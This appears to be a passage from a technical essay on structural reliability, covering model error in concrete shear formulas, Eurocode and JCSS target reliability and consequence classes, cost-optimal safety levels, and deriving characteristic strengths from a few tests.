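The Model Code 2020 values given earlier for reinforced concrete in bending were a mean of 1.09 and a V of 0.045. That V is less than a fifth of the V for the Eurocode shear formula. Of the three formulas for shear without stirrups, the Brazilian one has the mean closest to 1 but also the largest scatter, so it is unreliable for any particular beam.

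For the Eurocode formula, the equation for γ_Rd gives exp(3.04 × 0.238)/1.137, or 1.81. Slobbe and colleagues ran a full calibration with thousands of combinations of beam and load, and found that the formula needs a factor of 1.80 instead of the code's 1.5. The agreement is partly luck, because the short calculation leaves out the scatter in the concrete and the safety already in its characteristic strength. Still, model error accounts for more than 90 percent of the strength's share of the variance in most cases. When both formulas were calibrated to the same target, the Model Code formula allowed about 13 percent more design strength on average, only because it predicts the tests better.

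Whether existing Eurocode slabs are unsafe depends on the reliability target. Slobbe and colleagues used a β of 4.7 for one year, which the Eurocode treats as equivalent to 3.8 over 50 years. That equivalence assumes each year is an independent trial, but the formula's error for a given slab is the same every year. JCSS, the international expert group on structural safety, recommends a one-year target of 4.2. Slobbe and colleagues also ran a case with that target, using a lower reliability class and loads reduced by 10 percent. Converted to full loads and the existing formula, their result is a factor of about 1.55, so most of the shortfall disappears.

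Estimates of V for the same formula also differ. Sýkora and Holický's *Assessment of the model uncertainty in shear resistance of reinforced concrete beams* proposed only 0.15, with a mean that rises from 0.9 for beams with few long bars to 1.05 for beams with many. It treated the effect of the bars as a trend in the mean, whereas using a single mean for all beams counts that effect as scatter. Even with the lower V, γ_Rd is large, at 1.75 for the lightly reinforced beams and 1.50 for the heavily reinforced ones.

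### Hidden allowances

For decades, code committees covered much of this error by adjusting the coefficients in their formulas, which let them keep the same factor of 1.5 for bending, where theory is good, and for shear, where it is poor. *What We Can and Cannot Learn from a Single Shear Test* (Xu, Dönmez and colleagues, 2023) reports that the American shear formula gives strengths at the lower edge of the test results, about 65 percent below their average. By its estimate, the total safety factor in shear ranges from 1.7 to 8. A designer who sees only the published factors cannot know this, and a researcher who replaces the formula with a more accurate one could accidentally remove the hidden margin.

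A separate factor for model error avoids the problem. Slobbe and colleagues reduced the strength predicted by the Eurocode formula by 15 percent, so that about 5 percent of beams would be weaker than predicted. They then divided the concrete's strength by 1.39 and found that the formula needed a further factor of 1.37. Dividing by 1.39 lowers the predicted shear strength by only about 10 percent, because the formula takes the cube root of concrete strength.

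The 2023 edition of Eurocode 2 has a new shear formula and the separate factor of 1.4 described earlier. According to Feiri and colleagues, the factor is based on a mean θ of 1.10 and a V of 0.107, less than half the scatter Slobbe and colleagues found for the old formula. Code writers calibrated it for punching, in which a column pushes through a flat slab, and then applied it to beams. If beam tests scatter more around the new formula than punching tests do, 1.4 will be too low for beams.

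### Small test beams and deep slabs

A large beam is expensive to build and hard to break, so most laboratories test small ones. Barros and colleagues sorted their 751 tests by effective depth:

| Effective depth | Tests | Mean θ, Brazilian formula |
|---|---|---|
| under 75 mm | 8 | 1.80 |
| 75–150 mm | 76 | 1.22 |
| 150–300 mm | 457 | 1.04 |
| 300–600 mm | 132 | 1.01 |
| 600 mm–1.2 m | 55 | 0.82 |
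| 1.2–2.4 m | 21 | 0.70 |
| 2.4–4.8 m | 2 | 0.31 |

The overall mean of 1.03 mostly reflects beams 150 to 600 mm deep. The Brazilian formula corrects for depth only up to 600 mm, and its predictions start to become unsafe at that depth. Nearly half of the beams between 1.2 and 2.4 metres deep failed below 71 percent of their predicted strength, a shortfall sufficient to cancel the usual Brazilian load factor of 1.4.

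If one slab is twice as thick as another and the steel in both stretches by the same proportion, the cracks near the middle of the thicker slab are about twice as wide. The faces of a wider crack lock together less well, so the thicker slab fails at a lower stress, which engineers call the size effect.

Collins and colleagues tested the shear strength of a strip of slab 4 metres deep, 19 metres long and 250 mm wide. It failed under a load of 685 kilonewtons (kN). The 2014 American code predicted 2,615 kN, nearly four times as much. Its rule had changed little since 1963, when the available test beams had an average effective depth of 340 mm. The Canadian code, which is based on a theory of crack width, predicted 675 kN. The 2019 American code added a size effect and predicts 394 kN, which is safe but wasteful.

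The correction for depth in the old Eurocode formula is also too weak for this slab. The formula gives a θ of about 1.0 for the small beam and 0.6 for the large strip. With the strip's measured concrete strength, the formula predicts failure at a shear stress of 0.67 MPa. Dividing by 1.5 gives 0.45 MPa, which is still above the 0.41 MPa at which the strip failed.

A safety factor based on the average scatter can't protect a structure so far outside the tested range. If θ for the Brazilian formula had the same distribution at every depth, a value as low as the worst result, 0.29, would occur in about 1 test in 100,000. That result came from one of only two specimens deeper than 2.4 metres, and the other had a θ of 0.33. An engineer who extrapolates therefore has to rely more on the theory behind the formula than on its test record.

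For 20 Toronto specimens with effective depths from 110 mm to 3.84 m, the Canadian code had a mean θ of 1.08 and a V of 0.09, compared with 0.82 and 0.29 for the 2014 American code. This is good evidence for the theory, although all the tests came from one laboratory and Collins helped develop the theory. Designers can also largely suppress the size effect by adding a minimum amount of stirrups.

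### Test scatter and selection

Some of the variation in θ comes from the tests, not the formula. Two of the Toronto beams had the same depth, width and reinforcement, but the one with slightly stronger concrete failed at a lower load, 243 kN compared with 265 kN. One pair is weak evidence, but it suggests a test scatter of about 6 percent. Removing that from the Eurocode formula's V of 0.238 leaves √(0.238² − 0.06²), or 0.23, so test scatter hardly matters for shear. The same scatter in bending tests would explain all of the 0.06 that Galambos gave for compact steel beams.

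The selection of tests is harder to correct for. Reineck, Kuchma and colleagues built the database in *Shear database for reinforced concrete members without shear reinforcement* because committees usually developed shear rules from a limited and somewhat arbitrary set of tests. Compiling a database still requires choosing which tests to keep. Reineck and Todisco (2014) kept 222 of the 338 tests they had collected for *Database of Shear Tests for Non-slender Reinforced Concrete Beams without Stirrups*, and Dunkelberg et al. kept 214 of 574 for *The 2015 ACI-DAfStb Database of Shear Tests on Slender Prestressed Concrete Beams*.

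Compilers of shear databases commonly exclude beams that failed in bending, because these never reached their shear strength. Those beams carried their failure load without failing in shear, so excluding them removes some of the highest values of θ. A more dangerous error is to omit beams that were expected to fail in bending but failed in shear. These were weaker in shear than expected, and they may never get into a shear database.

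Researchers also add extra longitudinal bars to shear specimens to prevent bending failures. Floor slabs typically have a steel area of 0.4 to 0.8 percent, and Slobbe and colleagues believe such lightly reinforced members are too rare in the database. Barros and colleagues found lower values of θ for these members, as did Sýkora and Holický.

### Computer simulations and blind predictions

Engineers can replace the design formula with nonlinear finite element analysis. The software divides a beam into small pieces and calculates how each one cracks, crushes or yields as the load rises. This also has a θ, which depends on the software and its settings. Cervenka, Cervenka and colleagues, in *Uncertainty in the Simulation of Concrete Fracture and Comparison with Blind Competitions*, report these values for one program, from tests on 33 concrete members:

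| Type of failure | Mean θ | V of θ | γ_Rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punching | 0.97 | 0.076 | 1.16 |
| Shear | 0.98 | 0.067 | 1.13 |
| Bending | 1.07 | 0.052 | 1.01 |
| All types | 0.98 | 0.081 | 1.16 |

They recommend dividing any simulated strength by such a factor. Studies of other programs mostly found factors between 1.02 and 1.19, though one that included repeated back-and-forth loading found 1.35. The factors in the table correspond to a sensitivity factor of about 0.4, which treats model error as a secondary uncertainty. If model error were the main uncertainty, as in shear without stirrups, a sensitivity factor of 0.8 would raise the factor of 1.16 to about 1.31.

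These values of V may also be too low, because the analysts usually know the test results and, as Cervenka and colleagues warn, may adjust the settings until the simulation fits. Entrants in a blind contest can't do this, because they submit their predictions before the test. In the blind contest for the Toronto test, half of the 66 entries were between 1.5 and 5.5 times too high.

Cervenka and colleagues won that contest, but did much worse with the same program on a similar beam at Berkeley in 2021. For the case without stirrups, they predicted a load almost 50 percent too low, or about 25 percent if the beam's own weight is included, mainly because they had allowed for the concrete's shrinkage. With the program's default settings and no shrinkage, the error would have been 12 percent.

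An entry in a 2023 contest at TU Delft overestimated the strength of one prestressed beam by about 8 percent and of another by far more. It assumed a perfect bond between the precast beam and the concrete cast on top of it, but the beam failed at this joint. An allowance for ordinary scatter in θ would not cover such a mistake.

A good result in a blind contest is weak evidence too. The Berkeley winner came within 2.7 percent of the measured strength without stirrups. Xu and colleagues put the chance of such a close prediction at about 0.9 percent, given how little the entrants knew about the concrete, and called the contest a lottery. If each of the 59 entrants had an independent 0.9 percent chance, the chance that at least one would come that close was about 41 percent.

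Xu and colleagues then simulated the beam with three realistic sets of concrete properties. All three matched the measured compressive strength but differed in tensile strength and resistance to cracking. Without stirrups, the predicted strengths were 3, 36 and 79 percent too high. For the half of the beam with stirrups, the errors were 3, 10 and 14 percent.

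## Consequence classes and how safe a structure must be

The factors for loads, materials and formula errors are all chosen to meet a target reliability, and that target should depend partly on the consequences of a failure. If the roof of a hay barn falls in, the farmer probably loses some hay. The collapse of an office block could kill dozens of people, and the collapse of a full grandstand could kill hundreds, so it would make little sense to put the same effort into making all three safe.

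### Three classes in the Eurocodes

EN 1990 sorts structures into consequence classes and recommends a target reliability index (β) for each:

| Class | Typical structure | Target β, 50 years | Failure probability, 50 years | Load multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | farm building that people rarely enter | 3.3 | 5 in 10,000 | 0.9 |
| CC2 | homes and offices | 3.8 | 7 in 100,000 | 1.0 |
| CC3 | grandstand or concert hall | 4.3 | 9 in a million | 1.1 |

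The load multiplier, K_FI, applies to the partial factors on harmful loads. The usual factor of 1.5 on imposed load becomes 1.65 for the grandstand and 1.35 for the barn. One member can belong to a different class from the rest of the building if its failure would have more or less serious consequences.

A 10 percent change in load changes β by less than the difference between the classes' targets. In the lognormal formula, raising the strength by 10 percent adds ln(1.1)/√(VR² + VQ²) to β. For a member with a coefficient of variation (V) of 0.10 for strength and 0.25 for load, this adds 0.35, but the targets are 0.5 apart. Raising β by 0.5 would need a multiplier of about 1.14. Köhler tested the three multipliers on steel, concrete and timber members and also found smaller differences in β between classes than the targets imply. Within a single class, β varied with the mix of permanent and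 variable load by about as much as the targets differ between the barn and the grandstand.

Codes can also require more checking. In *Management of reliability and risk in the Eurocode System*, Calgaro and Gulvanessian describe the levels of design supervision and site inspection that EN 1990 links to the classes. At the lowest level, designers check their own work. At the middle level a colleague checks it, and at the highest level a separate organisation does. Checking may well matter more than the multiplier, since real failures come mainly from human error. Calgaro and Gulvanessian say that bridges are more reliable than buildings because their supervision, material control and inspection are stricter.

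The 2023 edition of EN 1990 adds CC0 for the least serious consequences and CC4 for the most serious. For CC0, designers may use other rules instead of the Eurocodes. SIST's *Eurocode* (2025), a draft amendment, applies the classes to masts. A mast in an uninhabited area can be in CC0 and one in a sparsely populated area in CC1. A tall mast in a city belongs in CC3 because there are people under it, even if the steel is the same.

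According to Formichi, who chairs the committee for EN 1990, the load multiplier also now appears in the table of partial factors, which makes its use clearer. A revised annex covers the quality of design and construction as well as checking and inspection. The target reliability remains a national decision, with 3.8 as the central reference value. Under the standard itself, CEN's *Eurocode* (2023), countries have until September 2027 to adopt the new edition and until March 2028 to withdraw conflicting standards.

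### When safety is expensive

The Eurocode classes consider only consequences. JCSS's *Target Reliability*, part of the Joint Committee's model code, also considers what it costs to make a structure safer. Its targets are for one year, and the international standard ISO 2394 has the same table:

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
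| Large | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Normal | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Small | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

JCSS considers 4.2, in the middle, the most common case. The consequence class depends on the ratio of the total cost of construction and failure to the cost of construction alone. Consequences are minor when the ratio is below 2, as for farm buildings and silos, moderate between 2 and 5, as for offices and apartments, and large between 5 and 10, as for theatres, hospitals and main bridges. If the ratio is above 10 and the losses are also large in absolute terms, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which may show that the structure should not be built.

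The cost of making a structure safer depends partly on how much its load and strength vary. If a load has a coefficient of variation above 0.40, as earthquakes do, a designer has to add a lot of strength to gain a little reliability, so JCSS recommends a lower target. If load and strength both vary by less than 10 percent, extra reliability costs little and the target should be higher. This reasoning makes the low earthquake target in the American factors of 1980 more defensible than it looked. It also supports lower targets for existing structures, which are expensive to strengthen.

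### One year or fifty

To compare the two tables, one has to convert between one year and 50 years. If P₁ is the failure probability in one year, and the years are independent, the probability of failure within n years is

Pₙ = 1 − (1 − P₁)ⁿ

For small probabilities this is roughly n × P₁. A one-year β of 4.7 corresponds to 1.3 failures in a million. Fifty times that is 6.5 in 100,000, or a β of about 3.8. The Eurocode accordingly gives 4.7 as its one-year target for offices. JCSS's common value of 4.2 corresponds to 1.3 in 100,000 a year, or 6.7 in 10,000 over 50 years, a β of about 3.2. An office that just met the JCSS target would be about ten times as likely to fail as one that just met the Eurocode target. The Eurocode's one-year target for farm buildings is also 4.2.

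The years are not independent, because strength, weight and formula error carry over. A building that survives its first year is therefore less likely to be a weak one. According to Köhler, the correlation between failures in two different years is the sum of the squared sensitivity factors of everything that stays fixed, and the simple conversion works well as long as this correlation is below 0.5.

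In a heavy building under a fairly steady load, the correlation might be 0.8. A one-year β of 4.7 then corresponds to a 50-year β of about 4.0, and the failure probability is half what the simple conversion gives. Such a building needs a one-year β of only about 4.5 to reach 3.8 over 50 years. If nothing changed from year to year, a one-year β of 4.7 would still be 4.7 over 50 years.

The choice of period also matters when a structure isn't meant to last 50 years. EN 1990:2002 does not specify whether designers should keep the yearly target or the lifetime one. If failures in different years are independent, a building meant to last 100 years with a yearly β of 4.7 has a lifetime β of 3.65. Keeping the lifetime β at 3.8 would require a yearly β of 4.8.

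### Finding the cheapest level of safety

Code committees have three main ways to set a reliability target. They can minimise total cost, limit the risk to life, or copy the reliability of past designs, as the Americans did in 1980. AI capability policies don't yet have such a target.

The origin of the Eurocode's targets is unclear. Vrouwenvelder (2023), in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*, lists values published up to about 1985, including both 4.7 for one year and 3.8 for 50 years from a 1981 German study by König and Hosser. The Eurocode values may well come from that study, but Köhler could find no document that derives or justifies 4.7. That value is higher than the targets in most earlier codes and higher than cost optimisation supports.

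Vrouwenvelder gives a simple version of the cost calculation. Let X be the amount of extra strength and C₁ its price per unit. The yearly failure probability falls exponentially with strength, P = exp(−X/a), so each additional amount a divides it by about 2.7. Over n years the total cost is

C = C₀ + C₁X + nC_f P

where C₀ is the fixed cost of construction and C_f is the cost of a failure. The total is lowest where one more unit of strength costs as much as it saves in expected losses:

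P = aC₁ / (nC_f)

Suppose an office block costs $10 million to build. A collapse would cost $30 million, including rebuilding, and each tenfold reduction in failure probability costs another $50,000 in material. The table shows the costs over 50 years, with the cost of strength counted from a yearly failure probability of 1 in 1,000:

| Yearly failure probability | Extra strength | Expected loss | Total | Total if strength costs ten times as much |
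|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $0 | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 | $650,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | $15,000 | $115,000 | $1,015,000 |
| 1 in a million | $150,000 | $1,500 | $151,500 | $1,501,500 |

Of these four options, 1 in 100,000 has the lowest total cost. Reducing the risk further, to 1 in a million, would cost $50,000 and save $13,500. If strength costs ten times as much, the owner should stop at 1 in 10,000, because the next step would cost $500,000 and save $135,000. This is why JCSS sets lower reliability targets where safety is expensive.

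The formula gives the exact optimum. A tenfold reduction takes 2.3a of extra strength, so aC₁ is about $21,700, and P = 21,700/(50 × 30,000,000), or 1.4 in 100,000. This corresponds to a β of 4.2, or 3.6 with the higher price of strength. A grandstand that costs the same to build and strengthen, but whose collapse would cost $80 million, has an optimal β of 4.4. That is only 0.2 higher than the office's, although the consequences are nearly three times as large. Both results match the middle row of the JCSS table, but a different price of strength would have given different results.

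Köhler's fuller version discounts future losses and allows for buildings becoming obsolete. It replaces 1/n in the formula with the interest rate plus the yearly rate of obsolescence. With 3 percent interest and 2 percent obsolescence, the best β for the office falls from 4.2 to 4.0. A private owner who discounts at 8 percent would choose 3.8, although the people inside the building are in the same danger. Köhler therefore uses society's interest rate, roughly 2 to 5 percent, for limits on risk to life, whoever owns the building.

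The calculation leaves out gross human error. Köhler argues that this doesn't change the best design, which depends only on how much the failure probability falls as strength is added. If someone forgets to install a beam, slightly thicker beams elsewhere will hardly help, so this kind of error raises the total risk without changing the best amount of strength. But extra strength does help against some errors, such as a builder putting in slightly too little steel. Where such errors occur, the calculation recommends too little strength.

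### Putting a limit on deaths

A cost optimum might still expose people to more risk than society accepts. Köhler, in *Target Reliability II*, adds a second requirement: society should keep paying for extra strength until saving one more life would cost more than it is willing to pay. In the simple model this limits the yearly failure probability to

P ≤ aC₁(γ + ω) / (SWTP × N)

where γ is society's interest rate, ω is the rate of obsolescence, N is the expected number of deaths in a failure, and SWTP is the societal willingness to pay to save one life. Researchers can estimate SWTP from the life quality index, which combines a country's income per person with its life expectancy and the time people spend working. Köhler quotes ISO 2394 values, based on incomes in 2008 and 3 percent interest, of about $2.8 million for the United States, $3.5 million for Norway, $0.7 million for Brazil and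 $48,000 for Mali.

For the office, with 10 expected deaths and the American figure, the limit is a failure probability of 3.8 in 100,000 a year, or a β of about 4.0. The discounted cost optimum just meets it. With 100 expected deaths, the required β rises to about 4.5 and takes precedence over the cost optimum. With 10 deaths, the same building costs and the figure for Mali, the required β would be only 2.8. Köhler stresses that these sums measure what a society can afford for small reductions in risk, and do not put a price on a person. But a rule based on national income still allows more danger for people in poor countries.

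The people at risk in a grandstand are also its load, so it is most likely to fail when full. The expected number of deaths should therefore be based on a full stand. The stand might hold 500 people on average over a year and 5,000 at a big match, so using the average would greatly understate the deaths.

Calgaro and Gulvanessian report an older rule, from a 1978 bulletin by CEB, the European concrete committee, that limits a structure's probability of failure based on the risk to each person. The rule multiplies an acceptable yearly risk by the working life and divides by the number of people in danger. With a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, a life of 50 years and 10 people, the limit is 5 in 100,000, or a β of 3.9 over 50 years, which is close to the Eurocode target for offices. For 1,000 people in a grandstand, β must be at least 4.9, far above the Eurocode's 4.3. The bulletin's table of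 failure probabilities, which ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, was considered too sensitive to include in the 1990 concrete model code.

Limits based on the number of deaths can neglect someone who works alone. At a given failure probability, a farmer who spends every day in a barn faces the same personal risk as an office worker, but the barn has a lower reliability target. Vrouwenvelder points out in *Target reliabilities in codes of practice* that some countries also limit the risk to each individual, and that this limit can be stricter.

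The public may demand more safety than any of these calculations would justify. France valued a life at €0.6 million when Calgaro and Gulvanessian wrote, a figure they thought low. By that standard, existing codes were much too safe, but they believed the public would never accept the extra collapses that cheaper buildings would bring. People seem to expect buildings to be far safer than roads. Calgaro and Gulvanessian quote a British risk of death from structural failure of 0.14 per million people a year, compared with 300 per million for American road accidents in 1969.

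### Coarse classes and whole buildings

Only three classes cover every structure from sheds to stadiums. Köhler and colleagues found β values from 2.4 to 4.5 in Eurocode designs. That range is about twice as wide as the gap between the targets for the barn and the grandstand, so some ordinary offices may be safer than some grandstands. Taking the cost of safety into account would help in principle, but Köhler concedes that engineers find it hard to tell which JCSS class a structure belongs to, because the table does not define "large" or "small" cost in numbers.

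It is also unclear whether the Eurocode targets are minimums or averages. One annex to the 2002 edition gives 3.8 as a minimum, and the next uses it as a target for calibration. If 3.8 is an average, roughly half of all designs can fall below it, but if it is a minimum, many existing designs do not comply.

A more serious problem is that the Eurocode targets apply to single members, while people are usually killed when a large part of a building collapses. If a structure had ten equally loaded members and the failure of any one would bring it down, a one-year β of 4.7 for each member would give the whole structure a β of only 4.2, assuming independent failures. Members usually share the same loads, so their failures are partly linked and the drop is smaller. Spare load paths, as in bridges with several girders, raise the β of the whole structure.

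The JCSS targets apply to the whole structure, or to the type of failure most likely to bring it down, while the Eurocode targets apply to individual members. This difference could explain part of the gap between JCSS's 4.2 and the Eurocode's 4.7 for a structure with no spare load paths. For most buildings, which have some spare paths, the Eurocode is probably stricter.

EN 1990:2023 deals with collapse mainly through a separate requirement for robustness, which means that an unforeseen event should not cause disproportionate damage. The usual example of such damage is Ronan Point, a London tower block where a gas explosion in one flat brought down a whole corner of the building in 1968. The code assumes that most structures designed to the Eurocodes are robust enough without extra measures. This assumption is a judgment about ordinary buildings, because it cannot be confirmed from the β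 of any individual member.

### Measuring how bad a failure is

β is also the same whether a load exceeds a member's strength by 1 percent or by 50 percent. Leblouba, Barakat and Awad (2025), in *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design*, simulated two members that each failed about 1 percent of the time, with a β of 2.3. In one, the load exceeded the strength by 1.0 unit on average when it failed. In the other, which had rare extreme loads, the average shortfall was 2.1.

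Their index starts from this average shortfall, divided by the standard deviation of the safety margin. If the margin follows a normal distribution, the result depends only on β:

average shortfall / standard deviation = f(β)/Φ(−β) − β

where f is the height of the standard normal curve. The severity-aware index, β_S, is the β that would give the observed shortfall in this formula. For a normal margin it equals the ordinary β. If the shortfall is more than about 0.8 standard deviations, no positive value fits, and Leblouba and colleagues class the severity as extreme.

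In their main case, a member usually carries a moderate live load but has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a load about three times as large, such as a crowd surge. Its β is 3.74, which looks safe, but its β_S is only 1.28. They recommend checking β first, then using β_S to decide whether the design needs more strength or redundancy.

The index draws attention to rare extreme loads, but it has several weaknesses. Its formula contains only the shortfall, although Leblouba and colleagues describe β_S as combining frequency and severity. One of their members fails 6.4 percent of the time but has a β_S of 2.72, almost the same as a member that fails 0.3 percent of the time. The main case also multiplies the random loads by the design factors of 1.2 and 1.6, so some of its "failures" are loads that the member could carry. Engineers have the least data on the extreme tail, which largely determines the index.

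A barn and a grandstand with the same loads and strengths would have the same β_S, because the index compares load with strength and does not account for how many people are underneath. Existing methods partly account for the consequences of failure. JCSS asks for higher reliability in members that would fail suddenly, and a cost optimisation includes the expected cost of failure. Köhler suggests dropping the common target and choosing the partial factors that minimise total expected cost across all the structures a code covers. That would take consequences into account without a separate index, but the code committee would have to estimate the cost of failure for every type of structure. Köhler acknowledges that these costs are hard to estimate even for a single building.

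## Design from a few tests: random variation and missing knowledge

To meet a reliability target, engineers need to know the average and the scatter of every strength and load. For ordinary steel and concrete, they have thousands of measurements. For a new product, such as a metal connector for timber beams, they may have three. Suppose three connectors broke at 50, 60 and 70 kilonewtons (kN), which gives a mean of 60 kN and a standard deviation of 10 kN. The engineer needs the characteristic strength, which is the value that only 5 percent of all such connectors will fall below.

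### Three tests or ten

If the true mean and standard deviation were 60 and 10, and strengths followed a normal distribution, the answer would be 1.64 standard deviations below the mean, or 43.6 kN. But three other connectors would have given a different mean and a different scatter. Annex D of EN 1990 therefore subtracts more when there are fewer tests:

characteristic strength = mean − kₙ × standard deviation

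The 2020 draft of the revised code from CEN, the European standards body, gives these values of kₙ:

| Number of tests | V known | V unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.31 | none |
| 3 | 1.89 | 3.37 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.92 |
| 30 | 1.67 | 1.73 |
| unlimited | 1.64 | 1.64 |

"V known" means the engineer already knows the coefficient of variation from similar products. Otherwise, the three tests give a characteristic strength of 60 − 33.7 = 26.3 kN. Ten tests with the same mean and scatter would give 40.8 kN.

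The factors are based on how far the next connector might fall below the average of those tested. Individual connectors vary with standard deviation σ, and the average of n tests is itself uncertain by σ/√n. The difference between the next connector and that average therefore has a standard deviation of σ√(1 + 1/n), so the factor is 1.64√(1 + 1/n) when V is known. If V is unknown, a larger number from Student's t distribution replaces 1.64, because the tests may understate the scatter. For three tests that number is 2.92, which gives a factor of 2.92 × √(4/3) = 3.37.

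The reduction of 33.7 kN therefore has three parts:

- 16.4 kN for variation between connectors, which would remain after any number of tests
- 2.5 kN because the engineer does not know the true mean
- 14.8 kN because the engineer does not know the true scatter

Slightly more than half of the reduction is due to missing knowledge, mostly about the scatter. About 22 percent of the time, three tests will show less than half the true standard deviation. If the connectors had broken at 59, 60 and 61 kN, the formula would have given 56.6 kN, which would be reckless to use. The draft code therefore requires designers to use a V of at least 0.10 when the true value is unknown, which lowers the result to 39.8 kN.

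CEN often prefers a cautious guess at V to an estimate from the tests. If experience with similar connectors suggests that V is no more than 0.20, the engineer can use a standard deviation of 12 kN and the "known" factor of 1.89. The characteristic strength is then 37.3 kN, which is 11 kN higher than before, even though the assumed scatter is larger than the measured scatter.

The engineer still has to get from the characteristic strength to a design strength. One method is to calculate the design strength directly from the tests, as the strength that about 1 connector in 1,000 will fall below. With four tests and an unknown V, this means subtracting 11.40 standard deviations from the mean, which gives this connector a negative design strength. The table has no value for three tests, but the same formula would give about 26 standard deviations.

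CEN generally prefers the other method, which divides the characteristic strength by the usual partial factor. With unlimited tests, the characteristic strength would be 43.6 kN and the design strength would be 60 − 3.04 × 10 = 29.6 kN, so the factor is 43.6/29.6, or 1.47. Dividing the three-test characteristic strength of 26.3 kN by 1.47 gives a design strength of 17.9 kN. For an engineer who knows only the three results, the chance that the next connector is weaker than this is about 1 in 30, compared with the intended 1 in 850. If V were known to be 0.167, the method would give a chance of about 1 in 370. Dividing by the usual factor relies on experience with similar products, and CEN allows it only where the tests are close enough to the factor's normal use.

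None of these factors helps if the specimens are unrepresentative. Three connectors from one production run may be much more alike than connectors from different years.

### A label that depends on the model

Engineers use "aleatory" for variation that they treat as random and "epistemic" for uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. Testing more connectors would reduce the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatory variation.

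In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatory in one model and epistemic in another. A lecture by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, gives the example of a weld crack whose growth depends on the metal's copper content, which is a random variable for a weld picked at random but a fact that someone could measure for one particular weld.

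A US National Research Council panel found the same problem with earthquakes. Its *Treatment of Uncertainty* compares two models of a region with few known faults. One places earthquakes at random over the region, so most of the uncertainty is aleatory. The other has individual faults in unknown positions, so most of the uncertainty is epistemic. Both models predict about the same average hazard.

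Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argue that the distinction between random variation and missing knowledge matters because missing knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, can make events depend on each other. If the three tested connectors happened to be unusually strong, every connector in the building is weaker than the engineer thinks.

### A spare that shares the same mistake

Suppose the engineer knows that the standard deviation is 10 kN, but can estimate the mean only from the three tests. The uncertainty in the mean is 10/√3, or 5.8 kN, and the total standard deviation for one connector is 11.5 kN. Under a fixed load of 25 kN, the reliability index (β) is 35/11.5, or 3.0, and the failure probability is 1 in 820. Because all the connectors share the unknown mean, the strengths of any two have a correlation of 0.25.

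A group's failure probability is the average of the failure probabilities calculated for each possible mean. The table compares this with the simpler calculation that treats the connectors as independent.

| Arrangement | Treated as independent | With a shared unknown mean |
|---|---|---|
| One connector | 1 in 820 | 1 in 820 |
| Ten connectors, each carrying 25 kN, where any failure causes collapse | 1.21% | 1.16% |
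| One connector and a spare that takes over the load | 1.5 in a million | 14 in a million |
| One connector and two spares | 2 in a billion | 550 in a billion |

The shared mean slightly reduces the risk for the ten connectors, because failures tend to occur together in the same buildings. For the same reason, a flood barrier that fails at its weakest segment is a little safer if its segments are alike. But the shared mean makes the spare much less useful than it looks. If the true mean is 60 kN, both connectors will be too weak about once in 18 million cases. If it is 48.5 kN, two standard deviations lower, this will happen about once in 11,000 cases. Most of the risk comes from the small chance that the engineer has overestimated every connector.

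If a manufacturer sells 1,000 connectors for use in many buildings, and each carries 25 kN, the expected number of failures is 1.2 whether the connectors' strengths are independent or share an unknown mean. However, the chance of ten or more failures is less than one in a million if the strengths are independent and about 1 in 40 if they share an unknown mean. An error in a shear formula similarly affects every slab designed with it.

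Likewise, a structure's unknown strength is common to every year of its life. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen show the effect with two examples, one with several components and one that involves time.

Sometimes nobody knows how strongly the failures of different components depend on each other. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) calculates the failure probability of a pressure tank with several components. The range is 3 to 4 in 100,000 if the components are independent, but the upper end rises to 19 in 100,000 with no assumption about dependence.

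### Confidence bounds and intervals

The Annex D factors agree with a Bayesian predictive distribution that assumes almost no prior knowledge. This distribution describes the next connector by averaging over all the means and scatters that remain plausible after the tests.

For a confidence bound, the engineer instead chooses a rule that would put the characteristic strength below the true 5 percent fractile in, say, 95 percent of repeated test series. For three tests with an unknown V, this requires subtracting 7.66 standard deviations from the sample mean.

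| Characteristic strength | 3 tests | 10 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive, as in Annex D | 26.3 kN | 40.8 kN |
| 75 percent confidence | 28.5 kN | 39.0 kN |
| 95 percent confidence | below zero | 30.9 kN |

The Annex D value for three tests is therefore too high in just under a quarter of cases. A manufacturer who wanted 95 percent confidence would have to run more tests or show that the scatter was already known.

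A third approach is to give ranges without saying which values within them are more likely. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, take a member with a mean strength of 50 and a mean load of 20, with standard deviations of 10 and 4, which give a failure probability of 2.7 in 1,000. They then let each mean vary by 10 percent either way, the strength's standard deviation by 10 percent and the load's by 25 percent. The failure probability then ranges from about 5 in 100,000 to 3 in 100, which they consider too wide to be useful. Aven and Zio (2011) list several related methods, including imprecise probability and possibility theory.

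Li and colleagues also tried a Bayesian version, with a coefficient of variation of 0.20 on each of the four inputs. The average failure probability was 2.2 percent, and the 95 percent interval ran from about 2 in 100 million to 16 percent. They then added five invented measurements of strength and load, which reduced the relative scatter of the failure probability by 63 percent. Li and colleagues present this as a gain in knowledge, but the measurements also suggested that the member was less safe. The measured strengths averaged only 43.6 and the loads 31, and the upper end of the interval rose to 24 percent.

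### One β or two layers

Engineers disagree about whether to combine both kinds of uncertainty in a single β. Combining them gives the connector under 25 kN a failure probability of 1 in 820. An engineer who reports the two separately would give a best estimate of 1 in 4,300, with a 5 percent chance that the true probability is higher than 1 in 190.

Those who combine random variation and missing knowledge regard describing ignorance as an ordinary use of probability. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) takes this view and calls it the majority position. The National Academies panel illustrates it with a coin. The outcome is random before the toss and merely unknown afterwards, while the coin is still covered, but a sensible person would accept the same bet at both times.

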